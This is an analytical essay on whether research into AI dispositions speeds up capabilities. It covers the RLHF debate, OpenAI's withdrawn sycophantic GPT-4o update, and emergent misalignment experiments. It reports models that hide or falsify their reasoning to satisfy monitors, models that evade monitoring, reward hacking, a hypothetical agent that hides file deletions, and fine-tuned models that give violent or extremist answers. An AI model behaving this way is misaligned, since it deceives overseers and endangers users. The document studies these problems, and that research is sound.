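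By 2026, Ngo had concluded that "alignment research" was too corrupted a term to save. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had repeatedly justified work on stronger models by claiming that it would help alignment more than it hurt. Ngo compares such claims to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. Ngo instead recommends research that seeks deep scientific understanding and is done by people with integrity. Researchers with integrity may well choose better projects, but they can't stop capability teams from using what they publish.

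### Differences of degree

Defenders of the separation don't need a sharp boundary. A formula for dividing a training budget is a finding about capabilities, and an explanation of why raters reward flattery is a finding about dispositions, even if some results in between are hard to classify. Those results would still be a problem for a regulator who had to rule on them, but a researcher can often choose projects that avoid them.

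It's also possible to do without the boundary and compare amounts:

ratio = safety benefit ÷ capability uplift.

Differential technological development is the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this idea, a finding that somewhat improves capabilities could still be worth publishing if its benefit to safety were large enough.

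*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) turns a version of this idea into a rule for funding research. According to the paper, alignment and capability have no standard dividing line. It therefore takes the scores of many models on many tests and measures general capability by the single scale that accounts for the most variation between models. The proposed fund would pay only for projects whose correlation with this scale, ρ, is below a chosen limit. The limit can be higher when the research produces more safety for each unit of help to capabilities.

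The rule is attractive because researchers could calculate ρ for many projects. But ρ measures a correlation between test scores, not capability uplift. Scores on a flattery test might be unrelated to general capability across today's models, even if explaining those scores gave developers a better training method.

The forum post *a note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that a project advances alignment more than it advances capabilities, partly because of timing. Suppose a finding saves safety researchers thousands of hours but brings powerful AI forward by a month. If the remaining safety work consists of steps that must happen one after another, the saved hours may not make up for the lost month. A commenter adds that most of the ways research could help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach almost any conclusion and will tend to favour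 their own work. The ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress also doesn't measure the total uplift from many findings.

Even so, comparing the amounts of safety benefit and capability uplift answers two of the critics' arguments fairly well. If a fault makes a model both unsafe and less useful, researchers can count both effects of repairing it. If a finding would help some users more than others, they can allow for who is likely to read it. The argument from a single learning process is harder to answer, because it implies that benefit and uplift may rise together as findings become more general. Researchers could keep the uplift low by studying only narrow questions, but they would have to give up theories that might help them predict how future models will behave. The argument therefore still applies to general theories of training, but not to every result about a tendency.

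Researchers could test this view by taking a theory based only on experiments with tendencies and using it to forecast which skills a new training run will produce. They would compare its forecasts with simple extrapolations from smaller runs. If the theory did better across many runs, that would be strong evidence that the two kinds of understanding are the same at this level. If it kept predicting tendencies but failed on skills, separating them would look much more realistic. Researchers could also test the view in the other direction, by checking whether the mechanism that Huang and colleagues found still operates when the rare examples teach a habit, such as admitting ignorance, instead of a kind of arithmetic.

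## The view that fixing dispositions speeds up AI by making models usable

One view is that a finding about how dispositions form can speed up AI even if capability researchers learn nothing from it. If a developer uses the finding to make an existing model more honest or reliable, more people will pay for the model, and the developer can spend the money on building a stronger one. This view differs from both sides of the argument about separating the two kinds of understanding, which assume that such a finding speeds up AI only if capability researchers learn something from it.

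ChatGPT is the standard example. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike of OpenAI says the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year before the chatbot came out. John Schulman, whose team built it, says its scores on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from those models' scores, but it was more accessible and usable. This kind of gain is deployability uplift, which measures how much a finding makes an existing model fit to release, sell or rely on, without adding to what it can do at its best.

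### From better behaviour to more capability

Suppose a coding agent can repair most programs but occasionally deletes a customer's files and hides the mistake. A safety researcher then publishes a reliable way to train this habit out. On the third view, the following would happen:

1. The developer applies the method and the agent stops deleting files, although its best work is no better than before.
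2. Banks and hospitals that wouldn't have risked using the agent start paying for it.
3. The developer's revenue rises, and investors offer it more money.
4. The developer spends part of this money on computing power.
5. It uses the computing power to train a larger model or run more experiments, and the next model is more capable.

The stronger model then attracts more customers, and the process repeats.

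A fix that adds a billion dollars to a developer's sales could speed up AI much less than a billion dollars spent directly on capability research. Some of the new customers will have left a rival, so the industry's total revenue rises by less than the developer's. Much of the money will go on serving customers rather than on research. If chip factories are already at full capacity, extra spending may mostly raise the price of chips. And if somebody else would have found the same fix three months later, finding it now brings these gains forward by only three months.

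Fixing dispositions could also speed up AI research more directly, because AI laboratories use their own models for it. If a researcher needs 12 minutes to check whether an agent cheated on an experiment, they can check five experiments an hour. If fixing reward hacking made it safe to check only one experiment in five, they could oversee 25 an hour. The gain would be smaller if the laboratory lacked the chips to run the extra experiments, but the laboratory wouldn't have to wait for sales or investment.

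Fixing a model's dispositions can speed up AI by making the model usable inside the company, even if the public never sees it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so bad behaviour may not be why it didn't release this one.

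### The dispute over human-feedback training

The most detailed argument about speeding up AI by making models usable concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published soon after ChatGPT's launch, defends the work against people who thought it had mainly sped up AI.

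Christiano argued that researchers need a working version of a basic method before they can study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also require a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems.

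Christiano thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to their profits. Christiano also doubted that leaving models badly behaved was a sensible way to slow AI down, because people would underestimate what the models could do and investment would rise more abruptly when they found out. Christiano compared the idea to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

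In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that their own work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, which Habryka considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Habryka also did not think that others were about to do the same work, since no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own version of the training except Anthropic,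 which many former OpenAI staff had joined.

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka were counting different things as investment. Habryka included spending inside companies such as Google and put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well products did. By those guesses, product performance accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that.

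Christiano then accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2–5%, but didn't think this would save much time. Overall, he guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the extra money to go to companies aiming directly at human-level AI, which would make each dollar count perhaps three to five times as much. There was also a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense.

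These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and human-feedback training was only one of the reasons for its success:

time gained from human feedback = time gained from ChatGPT × share due to human feedback.

Habryka's figures imply a gain of at least four to eight weeks, which is at least half of 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano didn't give a share, but thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. If that means a share of 10%, the gain is one to three days. The two results differ by a factor of 20 to 40, and the disagreements about the share and about ChatGPT contribute about equally to the gap.

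The main question is therefore whether supervised fine-tuning on good answers would have worked nearly as well as training with human feedback. Christiano's main evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback. Side-by-side tests suggested that the second was a real but modest improvement. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was designed for conversation and easy to try, and because few people had noticed how good language models already were.

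Habryka replied that human feedback can train a model for a much wider range of goals than examples can. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that preventing this would have been much harder with examples. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were far weaker.

Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI had apparently fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so both of the models being compared had learned from human ratings. The modest difference between them suggests that the reinforcement learning step added little, but it doesn't measure how much the ratings contributed. The two models may also have been trained on different data, which would make the comparison less reliable.

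### Later evidence

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and it soon became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method instead of human feedback. If so, Habryka argued, that method had produced something that wasn't commercially viable. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in a way that some older models trained without human feedback did not.

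Another commenter suggested that the two methods produce similarly good answers but human feedback is better at preventing bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers. If the commenter was right, tests of average quality underestimated the commercial value of human feedback.

Schulman's later answer partly supports each side. According to TwinMind's summary of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman thought that people could get close to ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning if they did several rounds and had humans edit the model's own answers. He thought a single round on answers written by humans would not be enough. So reinforcement learning had a substitute, as Christiano had claimed, but it took more work than plain imitation and relied on people's judgements of how a model should behave. A safety researcher who wanted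 to avoid helping companies sell chatbots would therefore have had to avoid the whole subject of how models should behave, not just reinforcement learning.

The timing of OpenAI's next model supports a low estimate of the time gained. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 was already in development while the team debated when to launch ChatGPT, and that some people wanted to wait. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Christiano had predicted that the public would discover how good the models were by then at the latest. OpenAI would probably have released an impressive chatbot in 2023 whatever it did in 2022, although Google and Microsoft might have been under less pressure for a few months.

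The leading laboratories all went on to use human feedback. This suggests that Habryka was right about its commercial importance, but it also makes it more likely that somebody would have developed it without help from safety researchers. Even Habryka's estimate of the time saved by ChatGPT as a whole is less than four months, and few methods for improving a model's behaviour have been as profitable as human feedback. A typical finding about dispositions would probably save far less time, though a rare one might save as much.

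### Safety methods that pay for themselves

An alignment tax is the capability or money that a developer loses by making a model behave as intended. The tax may be negative if a fix for bad behaviour also makes the model easier to sell. A forum post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, argues that this is good because companies will keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers prefer. On this view, the ideal safety method would be so useful that even a developer with no interest in safety would have to adopt it to stay competitive.

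The post's main example is training on human feedback, which made models less toxic and better at conversation and many other tasks. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that this training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced some capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights. The post also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

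One commenter objected that human raters reward two different things, helpfulness and harmlessness. The commenter expected that a model would be no worse, and perhaps better, if raters rewarded only helpfulness, since users often complain about refusals. On this account, the training benefits companies because it includes product development, and the safety part is still a drawback. The post's authors replied that human feedback improved GPT-4 in ways that went far beyond refusals. That is true, but GPT-4's base model already had many of the skills that the training made easy to use, so a good part of the improvement was deployability uplift.

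Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make today's products more useful and still leave safe versions of very powerful AI harder to build than dangerous ones. This could easily happen, because customers pay only for fixes they notice.

If a fix has a negative tax, meaning that it earns developers more than it costs them, they will adopt it without any law or pressure, which is good for safety. But they can also use the money they gain to build the next model. People who expect the AI race to continue at full speed anyway can treat that as a minor drawback. It matters more to people who want a slowdown and think one is achievable.

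### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because of a disposition. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring an older version three days later.

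A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what went wrong. OpenAI had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

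OpenAI then decided to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch. Under a rule like this, a finding about how to remove a bad disposition can determine whether a company releases a model. OpenAI's account also gives other companies some help in making their models fit to release. A developer planning to train on thumbs-up ratings could learn from it to test for flattery first, but would not learn how to make a model solve harder problems.

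In other ways, the episode counts against the third view. It depends on better behaviour attracting customers, but the users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model. Sycophancy includes several habits, and people may enjoy some of them, at least for a while, so a company that removed them all could lose customers. The fault also delayed OpenAI only briefly, because the company could return to the older version in about a day. Knowing more about sycophancy in advance would have saved it some embarrassment and perhaps a week or two of work.

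### Models that laboratories hold back

A fix would matter much more if a laboratory had a powerful model that it considered too unsafe to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies are in this position. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released.

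According to these sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

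If the sources are right, a reliable fix could have a larger effect than human feedback did in 2022. At that time, programmers could already pay to use the models behind ChatGPT, but nobody outside these laboratories can pay to use the models they are now holding back. The companies have already paid to train these models, so a fix could bring in a lot of new revenue without another large training run. If the researchers published the fix, every laboratory in the same position could use it at once.

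How much fixing a model's dispositions would help a company release it depends on why the company is holding it back. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Making the model more honest would not have reduced that skill. The model might have been safer to sell if it reliably refused to help attackers, but companies can also restrict who uses a dangerous skill. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

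Companies also release models whose dispositions worry them. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). A few weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, even though it was better at avoiding monitoring (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). If a company would release a model even without a fix, the fix makes the release safer but no earlier.

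Keeping the strongest models inside the laboratories would stop outside customers from using them directly, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal also wouldn't stop them from speeding up AI, because the laboratories could still use them for research and would give a model more freedom if they trusted it more.

### Whether safe release should count as a cost

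Many safety researchers would reply that the purpose of their work is to make models safe to release, so that people can benefit from AI. If a laboratory has promised to delay a model's release until it is safe, a method that makes the model safe ends the delay as intended.

This reply is convincing when the fix works, but a fix may only make a model look safe. Suppose a laboratory trains a model until its written reasoning no longer contains plans to cheat. The model may have stopped planning to cheat, or it may have only stopped writing the plans down. The laboratory might release it in either case. In the second case, the fix would speed up AI as much as a real one would, without making anyone safer.

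Even a real improvement can increase the danger to the public, because a company doesn't pay for all the harm that its product might do. Suppose a company will release a model once it thinks the chance of a disaster is below 1%, while the public would want the chance to be far lower. A new method cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Without it, the company would have kept the model back and the public would have faced no risk from its release. With it, the company releases the model and the public faces a risk of 0.5%. But if competition would have forced the company to release the model at 5%, the same method removes nine-tenths of the danger. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the risks of using the model inside the company.)

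Whether deployability uplift is harmful therefore depends heavily on what companies would do without the fix. The reports from 2026 are mixed, since OpenAI released Astra despite its concerns while both companies were holding back stronger models. Researchers can't settle this by examining their own findings, but they can ask which faults are delaying a release and whether their method would remove those faults or only hide them.

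Governments also have more control over deployability uplift than over capability uplift. Nobody can take back a published training method, but a government can still forbid the release of a model or limit the computing power that companies use to train the next one. If that limit were enforced, a company that earned more from a well-behaved model couldn't spend the money on a training run that exceeded it. The company could still use the model to look for more efficient training methods, so the limit would have to cover automated research too.

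## What emergent misalignment reveals about how fine-tuning generalizes

Emergent misalignment is probably the best-known finding about AI dispositions. It is also a finding about generalization, because a model learns one bad habit from a small set of examples and then shows many other bad habits. If the critics are right that a single learning process produces both skills and tendencies, research on this effect should have taught developers something about training skills. Researchers have studied it for almost two years, so there is enough evidence to check whether it has.

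### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues announced that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for help with a Python program, supplied code with a security flaw and didn't warn the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original model never did, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026). For example, the fine-tuned model told a user who was tired of their husband that having him killed could be a fresh start.

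Misalignment depended on the amount of training data. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little of it.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. The first was trained on the same requests, answered with secure code, and it stayed well behaved. The second was trained on the same insecure answers as in the main experiment, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. It didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from what the code implies about the assistant. Somebody who secretly adds flaws to a trusting person's program is probably malicious, but somebody who supplies them for a class probably isn't.

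Dubiński and colleagues repeated the second control with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, and asked the test questions in prompts that, like the training data, mentioned a class and legitimate purposes. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Under the same prompts, the secure-code control stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the legitimate requests reached only 0.3%. The stated reason for a request therefore affects what a model learns, but in some models it hides part of the misalignment instead of preventing it.

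Other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show that misaligned behaviour can depend closely on the setting. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples were insecure code and 10% were ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model passed the standard test almost perfectly, but gave misaligned answers to 25% of the same questions when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

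Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and that larger models were more prone to it. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports it in all four of the fairly small open models tested. After the models were fine-tuned on subtly bad medical, legal and security advice, between 17% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. Differences in the training data probably explain some of the disagreement.

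### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. Working at OpenAI, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Here x is the long list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in a text. Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and the matching a measures how active that feature is. Most of the a's are zero at any given point, so researchers can collect the passages that strongly activate a feature and guess what it represents.

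Wang and colleagues then searched for the features behind the misalignment:

1. They ran the model before and after harmful fine-tuning on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, and measured the average activity of 2.1 million features each time.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the model with each of these, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's state while it writes: x′ = x + αd. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it.
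4. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects. Strengthening one of these made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it improved the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues named the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. Wang and colleagues explain the misalignment much as the persona selection model does. They argue that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, so the model also takes on those characters' other habits.

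The misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead worked nearly as well. That seems too few examples to teach a model to program or practise medicine, so the fine-tuning had probably redirected abilities that GPT-4o already had, which supports the argument from selection.

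Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found a feature that responds to attempts to unlock an uncensored or evil version of an assistant. When they strengthened this one feature in a well-behaved version of the model, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features they picked at random from the same rankings had almost no effect. Only about a fifth of the features they had chosen by meaning could cause misalignment.

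Vetter and colleagues then asked what kind of text these features come from. Because the models' pre-training data is unpublished, they ranked a million documents from a public collection of web pages by how strongly each one activated each feature. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If such documents had created the features, training on them again might bring out the bad behaviour.

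Fine-tuning on the human-written documents produced little misalignment. Vetter and colleagues turned the documents into answers to matching questions, cleaned them up and trained models on them. The misalignment rate never passed 4.6%, and in the model that reached it, about a third of the answers made no sense. They also had another model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, and the models remained mostly coherent. In Gemma 3, the highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% under the same settings when the new pairs were based on randomly chosen documents. So the subject of the documents mattered, as well as how the training answers were written.

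Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether what mattered was the question-and-answer form or something about the way models write. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one, and that model-written text does this efficiently.

### Doubts about a single evil character

In experiments by Weckauff and colleagues, three of six harmful fine-tuned models still described themselves as well-behaved AI, which suggests that fine-tuning had not simply put a consistent villain in the assistant's role. In a further test, each model was shown one of its own earlier answers beside an alternative and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was highly harmful. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer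 97% of the time when it was harmless but only 14% of the time when it was highly harmful. A preliminary look inside the models suggested that they represent harmful behaviour and self-description almost independently, so fine-tuning could change one much more than the other.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They had models from four families play 100 people, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. In each role, the models answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers, a share that rose to 73% after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question again in the same role.

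But GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so more than half of the change came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The harmful data may have caused the rest. If so, emergent misalignment partly involves losing a skill, since playing a character well takes ability. The models seem to have kept their general knowledge. None of the four model families showed a detectable loss on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, although Costa and Vicente used only 228 of its questions and could have missed a drop of a couple of percentage points.

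Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. They argue that harmful training spreads to new prompts according to how similar those prompts are to the training data. To measure this, they gave the model each prompt before any harmful training and recorded its internal state as a list of numbers, p. They compared this with the average for the training prompts, c:

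distance = 1 − cos(p, c),

where cos is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. They did this for 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, then fine-tuned the models and scored their answers. The nearer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and data was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly.

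Li and colleagues also told some models to act evil without fine-tuning them, and the harmfulness of these models' answers had no consistent relation to distance. In another test, they found the internal direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. If the direction had represented evil in general, removing it should have lowered misalignment.

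These results are evidence against the idea of a switch that turns a model evil everywhere, but they don't rule out characters that appear only in certain settings, such as the one in the recipe experiment that emerged when users mentioned the sea. Researchers can also use distance to predict where bad behaviour will appear, but distance doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code would praise Nazis instead of just writing more flawed code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations: a hidden persona, the intent that the data implies, and properties of the training process. It leaves open why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely, partly because studies' set-ups differ too much for anyone to test the explanations against each other.

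The critics' argument is strongest for general theories of training. Research on emergent misalignment has produced many reliable observations but not yet a theory that people could apply to skills with any confidence.

### Harmless facts and out-of-context reasoning

A model can also change its character when none of the training examples is bad. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wrote 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. One question asked for the assistant's favourite composer, and the answer was Wagner. The researchers gave these answers an unusual format, mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples, and trained GPT-4.1 on the mixture. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in one set of tests, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Without that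 format, it behaved normally.

Owain Evans, whose group ran the experiment, told Qureshi (2026) that the model expressed Hitler's political views even though the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the training data. The researchers got a similar effect with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in online text. Someone checking the examples one at a time for harmful content would have found nothing to remove.

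This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions that its training data never stated and uses them in new situations. The model combines facts from separate parts of its training, and none of them needs to appear in the prompt. The model trained on Hitler's tastes had to connect the 90 answers with what it had learned about history in pre-training. Weckauff and colleagues note that researchers have described emergent misalignment as a special case of the same ability. On that account, the model infers from the insecure code what sort of assistant would write it.

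The two kinds of research come closest in the study of out-of-context reasoning, because the same process could produce useful knowledge. Suppose a model learns from one training document that a sensor reports temperatures in Fahrenheit, and from another that a control program takes them in Celsius. If the model writes code to connect the two, the program will misread the temperature unless the model joins these facts and adds a conversion. Developers would like to know how to make models join facts reliably, for example how often each fact should appear in the training data and in how many wordings.

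A researcher who studies dispositions could easily discover this by accident. They might vary the wording of the biographical facts to find out when a model adopts a dangerous identity, and learn that it connects facts much better after seeing each one in five different forms. That finding would help them screen training data, but it would also show how to teach a model the contents of a technical library. I think this is the line of research on emergent misalignment that most deserves a careful look before publication.

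The experiments so far show that models can join facts, but they don't provide a recipe for making models better at it. The Hitler example may also be unusually easy, since biographies and history books already collect the relevant facts in one place. The model had to recognize somebody it knew about, whereas the sensor example requires a conclusion that may not appear anywhere in its training data. Methods that help models with recognition might not help them reach new conclusions.

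Stronger models may join facts more readily. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment, which would fit this, but larger models also differ in many other ways. Evans told Qureshi that the relationship between a model's strength and emergent misalignment isn't well understood.

### Training on beneficial traits

If a few thousand bad examples can make a model behave worse in general, good examples might make it behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations designed to call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 areas of life and work. Each came with criteria for a good answer. They devoted 5% of one model's reinforcement learning to these conversations and 95% to OpenAI's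 standard mixture. They trained a comparison model on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and social benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Another model, whose special 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health, still improved on tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

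The improvement depended on the reward. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the conversations from all 12 areas but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, none of the ten alignment and health tests they compared improved significantly. One drawback of rewarding the traits was that the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But it still improved on nearly all the tests when they counted only questions that neither model refused.

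The trait-trained model also did better on some capability tests. It solved 30.5% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, while the comparison model solved 23.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 76.2% to the comparison model's 71.5%. It also scored 4.8 points higher in contest mathematics and 1.2 points higher in following instructions, but neither difference was statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues present these results as evidence that the training didn't harm capabilities, and they don't claim to know why the scores rose.

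One possible reason is that a model less inclined to cheat puts more effort into repairing the program, which would count as eliciting an existing ability by the definitions used so far. Another is that some of the traits, such as planning around risks, are partly skills. The conversations may also have come with better scoring criteria than the standard data they replaced, in which case equally careful criteria might have worked just as well with ordinary programming exercises. Running the capability tests on the model rewarded for general helpfulness would help separate these explanations, and repeating the training would show how much the scores vary by chance.

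A company that only wanted to sell a better coding agent might not care which explanation is right. It would adopt the method if replacing 5% of the training data reliably added seven points on a hard software test. This result is the best evidence for the critics' view in the literature on emergent misalignment, even though the research wasn't meant to improve skills.

### What someone training a skill could use

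In these experiments, the form of the training data strongly affected how far a behaviour spread. When Li and colleagues compared data with the same content in different forms, the versions written as code caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than those written as advice or ordinary chat. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by Evans, models trained on number sequences with bad associations, such as 666, gave misaligned answers when the test prompts had a similar format.

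This probably applies to skills too. A developer who wants a chatbot to use its knowledge of chemistry in conversation should train it on chemistry conversations as well as textbook pages. But developers have trained chatbots on questions and answers for years, and Vetter and colleagues turned web pages into question-and-answer pairs using a method that other researchers had published in 2024. The lesson overlaps with capability research, but a capability team would learn little from it.

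The distance measure has a similar history. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on improving model performance that uses the similarity of internal representations, among other measures, to choose training examples that generalize well. They applied this idea to bad behaviour. An improved measure could in turn help capabilities research, since a developer would like to predict which problems a set of exercises will help with. Li and colleagues built a more detailed predictor, which also works when somebody rewords a prompt. But they had to fine-tune a model and score its answers to hundreds of prompts before they could fit the predictor, so a developer couldn't use it to avoid that first training run.

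The lesson about implied intent seems much less useful for skills. The steps of long multiplication are the same whether the user wants to check a restaurant bill or commit fraud, and a model can learn them from either example. The user's reasons mainly affect what the model learns about the kind of assistant that would help. One commercially important exception is when a developer has many examples that teach a valuable skill along with a bad habit, and wants the model to learn only the skill. Knowing how the stated reason for a request changes what a model learns could help with that.

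The lesson that narrow data can shift a model's whole character is harder to judge. A developer who tried to use it in reverse, by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of superb programming to make the model behave like an expert in everything, would at best bring out what the model can already do. After harmful training, the models that Costa and Vicente tested behaved much worse but showed no detectable loss on MMLU, which suggests that character and knowledge can change separately. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models master the task in their training data before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task.

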